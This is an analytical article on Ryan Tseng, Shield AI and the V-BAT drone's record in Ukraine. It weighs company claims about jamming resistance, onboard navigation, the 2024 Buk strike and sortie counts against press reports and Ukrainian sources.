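# Ryan Tseng on V-BAT Drones in Ukraine, Jamming and the Case for Onboard Autonomy

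## Ryan Tseng, Shield AI and the first V-BATs sent to Ukraine, 2015 to 2023

Ryan Tseng is an American engineer and entrepreneur who co-founded Shield AI, a military technology company in San Diego, in 2015. The company makes V-BAT, a reconnaissance drone that takes off and lands vertically, and Hivemind, software that flies aircraft without a remote pilot. In the war that followed Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, both armies have used electronic warfare (radio energy that disrupts, deceives or locates an enemy's electronic systems) to cut drones off from GPS and from their remote pilots. Tseng argues from this that military aircraft need onboard autonomy, meaning software they carry that does the work GPS or a remote pilot would otherwise do, from finding the aircraft's position to replanning its route.

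He has a large stake in that lesson. In a Fortune profile, *Shield AI took its drones from the ‘Batcave’ to the battlefield*, Mathews (2025) credited V-BAT's early success in Ukraine with helping the company reach a valuation of $5.6 billion. By November 2026 its valuation was $28.8 billion, according to Shield AI's *Shield to acquire Echodyne in a transaction valued at $5.3 billion* (2026). So his account of the war, including the failure of his own aircraft, needs checking against other people's.

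### Tseng's career and the founding of Shield AI

Tseng has a degree in electrical engineering from the University of Florida and an MBA from MIT, according to *Ryan Tseng Chief Executive Officer, Co-Founder Shield AI*, a biography from the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics. Right after his first degree, he founded WiPower, a wireless charging company. He sold it to the chipmaker Qualcomm, where he ran the wireless charging group for about four years.

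The idea for Shield AI came from Ryan Tseng's brother Brandon, a former Navy SEAL who wanted to bring the methods of self-driving cars to soldiers. Ryan admired the mission but thought it was "a dumb business", as he recalled in June 2025 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank (transcript in CSIS, *Shield AI’s Ryan Tseng on Building an Autonomous Future for the DOD*, 2025). He changed his mind after he and Brandon talked to people who had the problem and he learned how SEALs clear a building, where somebody has to go through the door first without knowing who is behind it. The brothers and a third founder, the autonomy specialist Andrew Reiter, turned down a first offer of $5 million because the investor wanted them to give up military work. They took another year to raise $800,000 from an investor who did not set that condition.

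Ryan was chief executive until 13 May 2025, when Gary Steele, the former head of the software company Splunk, replaced him, as Shield AI (2025) had announced in March. Ryan became president. Sources have since differed on his title. Mathews called him chief strategy officer in December 2025, while *Autonomy Software Key To Restoring Precision To Munitions* (Trimble, 2026) called him president the following June. Brandon has also used the title of president, and because press reports often print only the surname, it is easy to attribute one brother's remarks to the other. Kyiv Post mistakenly called Brandon the chief executive.

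### From buildings to battlefields

Shield AI's first product was Nova, a quadcopter that flew into buildings ahead of soldiers to look for ambushes. It ran on Hivemind, which builds a model of the surroundings from the aircraft's sensor data and uses it to navigate, plan routes and avoid threats. Brandon told Booz Allen in *Shield AI's Brandon Tseng Discusses AI-Powered Autonomy at Tactical Edge* (2025) that a company quadcopter was in use in Afghanistan in 2018. Cushman's *Shield AI pushes autonomy industry forward* gives the same year for Nova's first combat use, but relies on a company post. Mathews reported that Israeli forces flew Nova into Hamas's tunnels under Gaza in October 2023. Shield AI has since discontinued it.

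Concrete and earth block satellite signals, so a quadcopter indoors cannot count on GPS, and a few walls often break its radio link too. This is why Ryan told the CSIS audience that the inside of a building or a cave is "a small version of an EW battlefield". Brandon traces the comparison to a Naval Academy classmate who flew F-18 fighters. At the time, jamming in Syria was grounding Predators and Reapers, the large American drones, and the pilot pointed out that his community faced Brandon's indoor problem on a larger scale. The brothers planned to write the software for quadcopters first and then adapt it for bigger aircraft, which they called "climbing the aviation food chain".

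A quadcopter inside a building and a jammed aircraft face a similar problem, since each has to work out where it is and what to do next without outside help. But indoors the walls are a few metres away and give the sensors plenty to measure, flights last minutes, and usually nobody is trying to make the interference worse. An aircraft thousands of feet above farmland has few features near it, can build up navigation errors for hours, and faces an opponent who changes equipment and tactics. Flying in buildings gave Shield AI a head start on the problem, but there was no particular reason to expect the quadcopter's methods to carry over unchanged.

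### V-BAT

Shield AI acquired V-BAT, its first larger aircraft, by buying Martin UAV, a firm in Plano, Texas. Ryan dated the purchase to 2020 in the CSIS interview, and Cushman repeated the date, but it is almost certainly a mistake. Shield AI (2021) announced the agreement on 28 July 2021, Defense Daily reported that the parties expected to close within ten days, and Brandon also gives 2021. The announcement came less than seven months before the invasion of Ukraine, which left little time to put new autonomy software on an unfamiliar aircraft.

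V-BAT takes off and lands upright on its tail. A single ducted fan lifts it straight up, and it then tips over to fly on its wings. It has a 12-foot wingspan and is about 9 feet tall according to Somerville (2024), in the Wall Street Journal report *American Drone Startup Notches Rare Victory in Ukraine*, though Ryan says 12. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian forces master American V-BAT drone system* gives its weight as 56.5 kilograms, including up to 11 kilograms of payload. The company claimed 11 hours of flight in 2021; Ryan now says about 12, and Mathews says 13. Published ranges vary more, from 300 miles in Defense One's *US-made jam-resistant drones helped Ukrainians cut through Russia EW* (2024) to 600 in Somerville's report, but the two would agree if the shorter figure is how far the aircraft can go and still return. Each one costs about $1 million, and less in bulk.

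V-BAT doesn't need a runway, which is a big advantage in a war like this one. Brandon told Defense One that airfields are "highly vulnerable points" because the enemy watches and targets them. He told Breaking Defense (2023) that V-BAT fits in an SUV and that a few people can launch it from a space 12 feet square. The US Coast Guard and Marines use it partly because it can also fly from a ship.

A reconnaissance drone is in one respect harder to protect from electronic warfare than a drone that explodes on its target. V-BAT has to work out the position of a target on its camera accurately enough for someone else to hit it, and then send that position back.

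### How jamming disables a remotely piloted drone

Those two jobs normally depend on two separate radio connections. A GPS receiver picks up signals from several satellites and computes its position from the time each signal took to arrive. The datalink carries commands to the drone and images back, by radio or satellite. An enemy can jam either connection by drowning out its signal with a stronger one on the same frequencies.

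GPS is the easier target. The signal comes from far out in space and has to cover a large area, as Ryan told CSIS, so it is very weak by the time it reaches the ground. Some round textbook numbers show how weak. Received power falls with the square of the distance. A GPS satellite is about 20,000 kilometres up, and the signal it beams at the Earth is equivalent to roughly 500 watts spread evenly in all directions. Suppose a jammer on the ground radiates 100 watts, the power of an old-fashioned light bulb, and has a clear line of sight to a drone 50 kilometres away. At the drone, the ratio of jamming power to satellite power is

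(100 ÷ 500) × (20,000 ÷ 50)² = 0.2 × 160,000 = 32,000.

If the jammer moves to within 5 kilometres, the ratio is 3.2 million. The satellite signal is less than a quadrillionth of a watt.

A receiver has some protection against jamming. It holds a copy of the code that each satellite transmits, which lets it pick out a signal buried under much stronger noise, and its antenna faces the sky, away from transmitters on the ground. With these protections, an ordinary receiver can withstand interference several hundred to ten thousand times stronger than the signal, depending on its design, and special antennas can do better. An ordinary receiver fails when the interference is 32,000 times stronger. Ryan said, as an illustration, that people turn microwave ovens inside out and blast them at the sky. An oven would transmit on the wrong frequency for GPS, but its power, around a kilowatt, is ten times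 that of the jammer in the example, so he was not exaggerating how little equipment jamming takes.

The datalink can fail independently, and distance also makes it easier to jam. A drone crossing the front flies away from its operator and towards the enemy's jammers. If it is 100 kilometres from the operator and 10 from a jammer of equal power, the jamming it receives is a hundred times stronger than the commands. The drone sends images back to the operator, so to block them the enemy has to jam the receiver at the operator's end.

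A drone can often survive the loss of one connection. If it loses only GPS, the pilot can steer by the camera picture for a while. If it loses only the datalink, the autopilot can follow its programmed route or fly home. If it loses both, the pilot cannot correct its course, and an instruction to return home is of little use because the autopilot doesn't know where the drone is. Inertial navigation, which estimates position from measured acceleration and rotation, can replace GPS for a time, but its error keeps growing.

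Spoofing means sending false navigation signals so that a receiver computes the wrong position. It can be worse than jamming because the receiver keeps supplying positions that look normal, and the autopilot steers by them. A jammed receiver normally reports that it has no position, so software can respond. An aircraft can detect spoofing only if it has an independent position estimate for comparison.

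### The first deployment

Before the war, in the July 2021 announcement, Martin UAV's chief executive, Ruben Martin, said that GPS and communications on the battlefield were "no longer assured", and Shield AI promised to put Hivemind on V-BAT to address this. But Nathan Michael, Shield AI's chief technology officer, told Mathews that the first V-BATs sent to Ukraine did not carry Hivemind and were not equipped for places where an enemy could jam their communications or GPS. Ryan likewise told CSIS that the company deployed some aircraft "pretty early on", suspecting but not certain that they lacked some of the right capabilities, and that they were "unsuccessful".

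The date of the first V-BAT deliveries to Ukraine is hard to establish. Ryan said that Shield AI got involved "right at the outset of the conflict". His interviewer, Gregory Allen, gave the year as 2022, and Ryan did not dispute it; Michael gave no date. Press coverage gives later dates. Dallas Innovates' *Shield AI Opens Office in Kyiv to Train Ukrainians*, citing the website Defence Blog, put the first deliveries in June 2024. Kyiv Post traced rumours of testing to the same month, and Defense One wrote that the company "originally" brought the drones over that June. In Rozouvan's *Shield AI's V-BAT UAS operational in Ukraine since August 2024* (2025), a company representative said that operations had begun that August. Somerville, writing at length about V-BAT's success in October 2024, did not mention an earlier batch that had failed.

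Most likely, a few V-BATs went to Ukraine in 2022 or soon after, probably as donations for testing, and produced no results anyone wanted to announce. That would explain why reporters later took the jam-resistant aircraft of 2024 for the first. But the evidence is what two executives said in 2025, and neither said how many aircraft went, who flew them or what happened to them. Executives have little reason to invent a failure of their own product, but they do have some reason to shape the story, because a drone that fails without Hivemind and succeeds with it is strong advertising for Hivemind.

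Ryan appears to have said nothing in public in 2022 or 2023 that bears on Ukraine. But Brandon told Breaking Defense at a trade show in October 2023 that customers were now warning him to expect no GPS or communications, and that his answer was "yeah I know, we've been working on this for eight years now". At the same show, Shield AI launched a system that it said allowed Hivemind to fly four V-BATs at once. If the first V-BATs sent to Ukraine had already failed by then, as Ryan's chronology implies, the company was selling as ready a capability that those drones had lacked.

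Other American manufacturers' drones did no better. Fornusek, in *WSJ*, summarised for the Kyiv Independent an April 2024 Wall Street Journal investigation into small drones from American start-ups. Users found the drones expensive, glitchy and difficult to repair, and Russian electronic warfare sent them off course. Adam Bry, whose company Skydio had supplied hundreds, admitted that American drones had a reputation in Ukraine for not working as well as others. Six months later, Somerville reported that most had flown off course, fallen out of the sky or struggled to take off. MacColl (2024), in *Shield AI’s Founder on Death, Drones in Ukraine, and the AI Weapon*, wrote that start-ups' drones had "almost universally failed" under electronic warfare, but was also relying on the Journal. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) provides separate evidence. On one visit, every forward drone unit told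 its columnist that the American drones the US military had brought for testing earlier in the war did not work well, either because they could not overcome Russian jamming or because they flew shorter distances than expected.

Ryan's explanation of his own failure is believable. CNAS (2024), a study from another Washington think tank, judged electronic warfare the most effective way to stop drones in Ukraine, and Somerville put Ukraine's losses to it at 10,000 drones a month or more. But Ryan's wider remark that most systems remain ineffective "for the same reason" goes too far. Ukrainians also complained about high prices, difficult repairs and short range, which are not jamming problems. Some American drones were useful for scouting and search and rescue, and Somerville named two other Western makers, AeroVironment and Quantum Systems, among the few with some success against electronic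 warfare.

The first deployment also cannot show how much autonomy V-BAT needed. Hivemind combines a way to find position without GPS with software that plans and makes decisions. The first V-BATs in Ukraine had neither, and it is quite possible that a replacement for GPS and a sturdier datalink would have been enough.

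## The 2024 redesign, the jamming tests and the first reported strike

Ryan told CSIS that after V-BAT first failed in Ukraine, Shield AI could "focus somewhere else, or solve the problem". It chose to solve it because its quadcopters already flew inside buildings without GPS. Mathews reported that the engineers took about eight months to put Hivemind on V-BAT. In *First defeat, then half a billion losses for Russia*, Brandon also told Graf, a Polish interviewer, that the failure came first and the systems that could cope with jamming came later.

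Mathews puts those eight months in 2024. That can't be quite right if V-BAT went through its jamming tests in June, as Defense One reported, because eight months before June 2024 is October 2023. Shield AI put its teams of Hivemind-flown V-BATs on sale that month. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Hivemind and V-BAT* described an August 2023 demonstration in which three of the aircraft monitored simulated wildfires.

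Coordinating three aircraft is a different problem from working out the position of one. Ryan told CSIS that people wonder why they don't see drone swarms in combat. He said this was because so much effort still has to go into "a stand-in for GPS".

### Finding a position without GPS

A GPS receiver measures its position afresh each time, so earlier errors don't carry over. Peter Lommel, then Shield AI's head of autonomy, explained in an interview with Shield AI (2019) that an aircraft without GPS has to combine data from other sensors to estimate its position, and that small errors add up over time.

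Inertial navigation is the usual starting point, because it needs no signal from outside and nobody can jam it. The aircraft measures its acceleration, adds that up to get its speed, and adds up the speed to get the distance it has flown. Suppose an accelerometer misreads by a thousandth of the force of gravity, or about 0.01 metres per second squared. The error in position after *t* seconds is roughly

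½ × 0.01 × *t*²,

which is 18 metres after one minute and 1.8 kilometres after ten. Expensive sensors do far better, but their errors grow too.

An error in heading is simpler to picture. If an aircraft believes it is flying due east but is really one degree off, then after 60 kilometres it is

60 km × tan 1° ≈ 1.05 km

to one side of where it thinks it is. After 140 kilometres the gap is 2.4 kilometres. Heading matters again when the aircraft locates a target. If its camera points one degree away from where the software thinks it points, a target 10 kilometres off will appear about 175 metres from its true position, and a rocket aimed there will probably miss.

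Cameras can slow the drift or remove it. One method slows it by estimating the aircraft's movement from one picture to the next. Lommel compared this to looking out of a car window. If the scenery shifts to the right between two pictures, the camera has either moved to the left or turned to the left without moving, and the software has to tell the two apart. Adding up thousands of these small movements gives a position, but each one contains a small error, so the estimate still drifts. The second method compares the picture with a stored map. A match gives the aircraft's actual position and removes the drift built up since the last match.

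Like Shield AI, the drone maker Skydio used visual navigation. In the House Armed Services Committee's *Fielding Technology and Innovation* (2026), the transcript of a September 2024 hearing, Skydio's Mark Valentine explained that the company had repurposed the cameras its drones use to avoid obstacles. Its software compared pictures about 60 times a second. Valentine said that one drone flew for 40 minutes in the rain in Ukraine, under jamming and spoofing, and landed about 20 feet from its operator.

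Tseng told CSIS that a camera looking at the ground works in only one of about eight big conditions. He didn't list all eight, but he mentioned cloud, night and ocean. He probably meant the eight combinations of clear or cloudy sky, day or night, and land or water, of which only a clear day over land suits an ordinary camera. Cameras work more than an eighth of the time, though, because most flights in Ukraine are over land, operators can often wait for better weather, and a thermal camera works on some nights.

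Still, an aircraft that has to fly in all eight conditions needs other sensors, and Ryan named several:

- Star cameras give a very accurate direction, but they need a clear view of the sky and work best at night.
- Radio receivers can measure the direction or distance of transmitters in known places, provided that the enemy hasn't jammed those as well.
- Magnetometers work as a compass through cloud and darkness. Some systems also match small variations in the Earth's magnetic field to a map, although the aircraft's own electrical currents disturb the reading.

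Software then combines all of these into one estimate, giving more weight to the sensors with less uncertainty. Suppose the inertial system puts the aircraft at one point, give or take 300 metres, and a map match puts it 200 metres further north, give or take 100. The standard method weights each by one over the square of its uncertainty. The weights are 1/90,000 and 1/10,000, so the map match gets nine tenths of the total and the estimate moves 180 metres north. The new uncertainty is about 95 metres, slightly better than the map match alone. The method's weakness is that it needs a reasonable starting point and a realistic estimate of each sensor's error.

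Ryan was listing sensors that people in the field use, and he did not say which of them V-BAT carried in 2024. Somerville mentioned software and internal maps, so V-BAT probably compared camera images with a map.

### Two days against seven jammers

Ukrainian testers ran seven jammers at full power over two days at a range west of Kyiv to try to bring V-BAT down. Somerville, relying on the testers and a Ukrainian military document, reported that it kept flying. Defense One obtained a June report from the Ukrainian military, possibly the same document, and wrote that V-BAT worked under heavy jamming in ways other drones could not. Mathews later reviewed Ukrainian documents that also called the test a success. Outside sources support this part of the company's account of 2024 better than any other.

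Brandon told Defense One that V-BAT flew within 1,000 metres of the jammers and was unaffected. By the same arithmetic as for the jammer 50 kilometres away, even a 100-watt jammer's signal would be 80 million times stronger than the satellite's at that distance, and no ordinary GPS receiver could work. So V-BAT could evidently stay in the air without GPS.

But staying in the air is a fairly easy test. An autopilot can keep an aircraft level with inertial sensors alone while it drifts miles off course. None of the reporters gave the jammers' power, said whether the testers also tried spoofing, or compared V-BAT's estimate of its position with its actual position. The position comparison matters most because the drone's job is to supply coordinates.

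The results did not convince everyone. Brandon said the doubts came from sceptics "on the NATO side, on the American side" who thought V-BAT would fail like every other drone and wanted to see it face the enemy. Ryan remembered the Ukrainians themselves saying that two days on the range were "not enough" and that they needed to see the aircraft cross the front line. Both accounts may be true. Shield AI trained Ukrainian operators and prepared for a real mission.

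### Sixty kilometres in the wrong direction

The first attempt failed almost as soon as V-BAT left the ground. The only public account appears to be the one Ryan gave at CSIS in June 2025. The engineers had asked the Ukrainians when GPS would be available. The Ukrainians said their own jammers, which protect against Russian attacks, would begin to interfere at an altitude of about 200 feet. So the engineers designed V-BAT to start with GPS on the ground and switch to its other navigation system at 200 feet.

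The aircraft lost GPS at a height of about two feet but still took off, flew some 60 kilometres in the wrong direction and began to circle. Ukrainians and Shield AI employees chased it by car, hanging out of the side with a laptop to locate it, and eventually brought it down in a field of sunflowers. Somerville's figures of 600 miles in 12 hours give an average speed of about 80 kilometres an hour. At that speed, the aircraft would have flown the wrong way for about 45 minutes.

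Ordinary drift can't explain this. A heading error of one degree would have left V-BAT one kilometre off course, and this aircraft was much further off than that. Its heading was probably wrong from the start. Navigation systems often establish a heading by comparing the aircraft's direction of movement, measured by GPS, with the direction its inertial sensors report, and an aircraft that has risen two feet has hardly moved enough to compare. The software may instead have waited until 200 feet to switch over, and by then no longer had an accurate position. Ryan did not say which part went wrong.

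The 200-foot figure had some basis. Trees, buildings and hills block a jammer's signal near the ground, so an aircraft often keeps GPS until it climbs into the jammer's line of sight. But the height at which this happens depends on where the jammers are, and someone can park one next to the launch site. The engineers had treated a height that varies by place and day as fixed. Shield AI had prepared V-BAT to lose GPS in flight, but not to take off without it. A safer design would check the GPS signal directly instead of judging it by altitude, and would be able to take off with no signal at all.

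Surprisingly, two days of jamming had not exposed the fault. If the range tests came first, as the dates suggest, V-BAT probably had working GPS at launch there and encountered jamming only once it was airborne. The seven jammers would then not have tested whether it could launch without GPS.

Ryan said the team changed the software within 24 hours and replanned the operation 24 hours after that. The change was probably small, because entering the launch position by hand and starting the other navigation system on the ground is much less work than writing a navigation system, which had taken months. Ryan also said that no V-BAT sortie in Ukraine since then had GPS at any point, which is consistent with a fix that removed GPS from the launch. In his account, the quick repair decided whether the team went home or had any effect on the war. That part of the story flatters the company, but he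 also mentioned the 60 kilometres when he didn't have to.

### The August mission

In August 2024, a group of Ukrainian special operators near the south-eastern city of Dnipro tried V-BAT after Russian jamming had defeated their reconnaissance drones. Brandon called the group "a very, very small, volunteer element" in Defense One's *Shield AI to train Ukrainians on jam-resistant drones* (2025). V-BAT crossed the front, found a Russian Buk air defence system and sent back its position, and the Ukrainians hit the Buk with rockets. The detailed accounts all agree on these events but differ on almost everything measurable.

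| Account | Speaker or evidence | Distance | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somerville | "Tseng" | More than 60 miles flown | One missile system |
| Defense One | Brandon | 40 km to the front, then 100 km past it | "11 Buks" |
| Rozouvan | Company representative | About 100 km behind the front | Buk-M1 systems, plural |
| CSIS | Ryan | "Deep", no figure | One SA-11, worth about $100 million |
| Mathews | Ukrainian documents | A 60-mile mission | One missile system |

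Sixty miles is 97 kilometres, so the distances agree if the 60 miles counts only the flight beyond the front. But Somerville and Mathews both seem to give the length of the whole mission. If V-BAT took off 40 kilometres behind the front and flew 97 in all, it got about 57 kilometres into Russian-held territory.

The weapon reportedly used makes the shorter distance more likely. Brandon and the company representative said that the Ukrainians used HIMARS, an American truck-mounted rocket launcher, and Brandon specified "airburst rounds". HIMARS normally fires a guided rocket with a range of about 80 kilometres, and one version bursts above the ground and scatters metal fragments. With this rocket, a launcher some way behind the front could reach a target 57 kilometres past it, but not 100. HIMARS can also fire ATACMS, a larger missile with more than enough range, and Ukraine had some by then.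 The longer distance is therefore possible, but it would require a different weapon from the one Brandon seems to describe.

"11 Buks" is probably a transcription error. The NATO name for the Buk is SA-11, and a reporter could easily mishear "SA-11 Buks" and supply the missing word, which Defense One printed in brackets. Nobody else has described a loss on that scale, and the Shield AI representative is unlikely to have left it out, although a full Buk-M1 battalion does have about eleven main vehicles, counting its command post and radar.

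Ryan said the Ukrainians destroyed "an SA-11" and put its price at roughly $100 million, without citing a source. That is a plausible price for a whole battalion's equipment, but far too much for one launcher, which press estimates usually put at around $10 million. Unless the Ukrainians destroyed most of a battalion, he gave the price of all its equipment for the loss of one part of it.

The public record of the reported strike began with Brandon Tseng, who told the House Armed Services Committee on 16 September 2024 that the Ukrainian military had used V-BAT in a deep targeting mission under jamming. He named no place or target. In his written testimony for the same hearing, *Brandon Tseng’s Statement for U.S. House Armed Services Committee* (2024), he claimed "strategic effects" but was no more specific.

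The details came out six weeks later in the Wall Street Journal, which attributed them to "Tseng". Kyiv Post's summary of the article attributed the range test to Ukrainian testers and a document, and the mission to "Shield AI's CEO", who would have been Ryan. But Brandon is the likelier source, because he watched the operation in person, according to Defense One, and was giving interviews about it that same day.

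The Journal quoted a pilot with the call sign Kord, who had tested V-BAT, as saying that it "feels like a good drone for battle" and that many drones don't pass the test. The article does not quote him on the Buk, so Defense One overstated his comments when it wrote that a Ukrainian operator had backed up Brandon's account in the Journal.

The best evidence for the mission is the Ukrainian documents Mathews reviewed, which described it as successful. Mathews did not quote them, so it's hard to know whether they record a destroyed Buk or just a flight that found one. None of the accounts cites a photograph, a video or a Russian admission. It is reasonable to believe that a V-BAT flew deep into jammed airspace and found an air defence system, and fairly likely that the Ukrainians then destroyed it. The number of launchers, the price and the longer distance come only from the company.

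If the strike went as described, onboard navigation was only part of the reason. Somerville wrote that "most radios" would not work along the route, and Ryan spoke of "heavily contested" communications, but some connection must have survived for V-BAT to report what it saw. Neither brother said whether Hivemind recognised the Buk or a person spotted it in the pictures. The rockets also faced jamming. Weeks after the strike, Brandon told Congress that HIMARS rounds that depend mainly on GPS rarely hit anything in Ukraine. Good coordinates could not fix that, although an airburst warhead can damage a target despite a small miss.

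Endurance probably mattered as much as any of this. Brandon told Defense One that the Ukrainians had some aircraft that could fly 60 or perhaps 100 kilometres, but these could stay over the target area for only 10 or 15 minutes, while V-BAT could stay for 8 to 11 hours. Eleven hours is too high for a mission this deep, because flying 140 kilometres out and back at 80 kilometres an hour takes three and a half hours of a 12-hour flight. The remaining eight and a half hours still give V-BAT at least 34 times as long to look for a missile launcher that moves and hides.

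## V-BAT's record in Ukraine, 2025 to 2026

Brandon Tseng watched the August 2024 mission in person. For V-BAT to matter in the war, Ukrainian crews had to fly it regularly without a founder present, and they needed more than a handful of aircraft.

Shield AI opened an office in Kyiv in January 2025 and staffed it with engineers, mission operators and technical specialists, Khomenko reports in *US-Based Shield AI Partners With Ukraine’s Unmanned Systems Forces, Opens Kyiv Office*. It also began training crews from the Unmanned Systems Forces, the Ukrainian military's drone branch, to take V-BATs to the front, according to Defense and Munitions' *Shield AI starts training with Ukraine Unmanned Systems Forces*. Many of the crews were therefore still learning in early 2025, which affects how to read the later flight totals.

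### The fleet and who paid for it

By December 2025 Shield AI had sent more than 16 V-BATs to Ukraine, Mathews reported, and European allies had bought most of them. James Lythgoe, a former Royal Marine who runs the company's Ukrainian operations, said it had donated four V-BATs to one unit of the Unmanned Systems Forces (Rozouvan, 2025, *Shield AI pairing V-BAT with strike platform made by unnamed Ukrainian company*). Mathews also listed Ukraine among the countries Shield AI began selling to in 2025. That August, the Ukrainian defence ministry named the company a verified business partner, which let it compete for state contracts.

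Sixteen V-BATs is a small fleet for such a long front line. Ukraine reportedly asked for more than 200, but no order of that size seems to have followed. Shield AI's plant near Dallas builds about 200 a year, so the request would have taken a full year's production. It would also have cost around $200 million at the usual price, compared with about $16 million for the 16. Cost probably explains much of the gap, since Ukraine can buy many small drones for the price of one V-BAT.

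### What the totals count

On 17 April 2025, Shield AI (2025) announced that its Kyiv team had completed more than 130 sorties alongside Ukrainian forces. The total included both training and operational flights, but the company did not say how many of each. On 9 June, Ryan Tseng told CSIS that he thought the total had passed 170. In December, Mathews published a different kind of figure from the company.

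| Date | Figure | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | More than 130 sorties | Shield AI | Flights in Ukraine, including training |
| June 2025 | More than 170 sorties | Ryan, at CSIS | Flights in Ukraine since the August 2024 mission |
| December 2025 | More than 35 missions | Company, in Mathews | Missions during 2025 |
| December 2025 | More than 200 targets | Company, in Mathews | Russian targets identified during 2025 |

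A sortie is one flight, including a training flight. A mission has a military purpose and may take several sorties. A target found is something a crew saw and identified, whether or not anybody fired at it. If a V-BAT finds six trucks on Monday, no launcher is free to hit them, and another V-BAT finds the same six on Tuesday, the company could count two missions and twelve targets found, depending on how it keeps its records, even though no truck was damaged.

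Combat missions also appear to have made up a small share of the flying. Between the April and June announcements, V-BATs flew about 40 sorties in 53 days, roughly five a week. The company's mission count for 2025 averages less than one a week. Some missions needed more than one flight, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Training and testing probably account for much of the rest. If the fleet had numbered 16 all year, each aircraft would have flown about two missions on average. That seems low for an aircraft that its maker describes as decisive, although a few long flights against well-chosen targets can be more useful than hundreds of short ones.

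Ryan's claim that none of these sorties had GPS is plausible near the front. But he was including training flights, and a crew can practise for jamming by switching the receiver off. So the figure shows that V-BAT routinely flies without GPS, but it is weaker evidence of how often enemy jamming has forced it to.

Nobody outside the company appears to have confirmed any of the figures in the table. Mathews reviewed Ukrainian documents on the summer 2024 tests, but attributed the 2025 totals to Shield AI. There is no public count of targets destroyed, though Mathews wrote that the company's drones had helped destroy some $400 million worth of Russian weapons, without saying whose estimate that was. If that total includes the Buk at Ryan's price of $100 million, a quarter of it depends on one price that is probably far too high.

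### The spring and autumn of 2025

The best-described operation of 2025 took place in April, south of Zaporizhzhia. In Mathews's account, a V-BAT flew about 80 kilometres into Russian-held territory over two days, identified two military headquarters and barracks, and helped the Ukrainians destroy them. The aircraft can stay up for about 13 hours at most, so the mission must have taken at least two flights.

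Mathews wrote that Russian pilots were controlling FPV drones from these buildings. An FPV drone is a small, cheap aircraft that a pilot steers into its target using live video from its camera. Most can fly only 10 or 20 kilometres from their pilot, so a pilot 80 kilometres behind the front would need a chain of relays or an internet connection. The pilots may have used one of these, or they may have slept in these barracks and worked closer to the front. The 80 kilometres may also be the distance V-BAT flew rather than the buildings' distance from the front.

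The same month, Russia hit a hangar in Kyiv with two Shahed-136s, long-range drones that explode on their targets. Thirty Shield AI employees had been working there two weeks earlier, but Lythgoe had moved them because he was worried about the attention V-BAT was attracting. Nobody was hurt. Mathews saw a photograph and video of the wreckage, so there is good evidence for the damage. It's reasonable to infer that Russia was targeting Shield AI, given the timing and a warning Lythgoe said he had received that the Russians were "very aware of a new capability". But Russia was regularly sending Shaheds at Kyiv that spring.

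By September, Shield AI wanted to expand V-BAT's role beyond supplying coordinates for rocket strikes. Lythgoe told Rozouvan at a London arms fair that the company had begun testing V-BAT with a loitering munition, a drone that can circle while it waits for a target and then dives on it. V-BAT sends targeting data to the munition, which is made by an unnamed Ukrainian company. Shield AI was also installing Hivemind on the munition, the first time it had put the software on another company's hardware in Ukraine.

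The pair is attractive because a munition already in the air nearby could reach a launcher sooner than a rocket could. Passing coordinates up to a headquarters and down to a rocket battery can easily take ten minutes, and by then a launcher driving away at 40 kilometres an hour is almost 7 kilometres from its old position. Lythgoe expected the pair to be operational before the end of 2025, but no public account seems to confirm that it was.

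### Over the Black Sea

CBS News' *American-made technology guiding Ukraine's strikes into Russia* (July 2026), reported from Kyiv, describes a V-BAT flight in early March. The drone was searching the Black Sea for Russian targets. As it approached a gas field off Ukraine's southern coast, the operators watching its video feed saw what looked like Russian soldiers and military equipment.

Visual navigation works poorly over open water. If GPS was jammed on that flight, as it often is over the Black Sea, V-BAT needed other sensors or a view of the coast to limit its position error.

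The Libertarian Institute, an American think tank that opposes US involvement in foreign wars, published more of the operators' opinions the same day. *Ukraine Using American Drones for Intelligence Collection Inside Russia* (Anzalone, 2026), which apparently draws on the CBS report, quotes an operator who praised V-BAT's ability to see a target from far away and said that the unit's other systems "can't compete with it in terms of endurance or communications". This is about the most useful praise V-BAT has received, because it comes from someone who flies it and compares it with the alternatives.

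But it covers only the systems this unit uses. Raybird, a Ukrainian reconnaissance drone whose maker advertises more than 20 hours of flight, also has a satellite link for live video over long distances, according to Militarnyi's *Satellite Communications Integrated into Ukrainian Raybird UAV to Expand Reconnaissance Range*. So V-BAT may well be the unit's best aircraft without being the best in Ukraine. Lythgoe's April 2025 claim that V-BAT was the "only" long-endurance aircraft to get through both sides' jamming is even harder to accept without a comparison.

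Anzalone also reported that operators credited V-BAT with making more deep attacks possible, mostly around the Black Sea, and that in June Ukraine doubled the number of attacks it made at least 30 miles from the front. It is unclear how much of that increase was due to V-BAT, because Ukraine had also acquired many more strike drones that could reach that far. In PBS's *Ukraine's drone chief says push to cripple Russia in Crimea*, Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, emphasised Starlink instead. He said that wherever it reached in Crimea, his forces could destroy even a heavily defended target with an average of three drones.

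### Starlink and flight "without communications"

V-BAT also seems to depend on Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX. Anzalone wrote that V-BAT communicates through a Starlink terminal, but there is no second public source for this. Shephard's *UAS Technology Report 2025* (2025) reported that Shield AI confirmed both the new V-BAT and earlier versions can use satellite communications, but that could mean any network. Starlink is the obvious choice in Ukraine, so the claim is probably right.

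A satellite link solves much of the datalink problem, because a drone's distance from a satellite overhead hardly changes as it flies past the front. Starlink satellites orbit about 550 kilometres up, compared with 20,000 for GPS, so at equal power their signals would arrive

(20,000 ÷ 550)² ≈ 1,300

times stronger. The terminal also points a narrow beam at the satellite, which leaves most jammers on the ground outside it.

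Russia's Volna Kupol Garant system can still suppress Starlink over 20 square kilometres, a Ukrainian defence ministry adviser said in Euromaidan Press' *Russia has found way to jam Starlink and take down Ukraine’s drones* (2026). If that area is a circle, it is about 5 kilometres across, and a V-BAT flying at 80 kilometres an hour would cross it in under four minutes. Software that can hold a course for that long is enough to get the aircraft through. But Russia will put these jammers around the things it most wants to hide, which is where the crew most needs images from the aircraft.

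In April 2025, Shield AI said that the Unmanned Systems Forces had praised V-BAT's ability to operate "without GPS or communications". That June, Ryan more cautiously spoke of "heavily contested communications", and Shield AI's current product page, *V-BAT*, likewise uses "comms-contested". The weaker wording fits the evidence better because CBS described operators watching a video feed, and an operator quoted by Anzalone listed communications among the aircraft's strengths.

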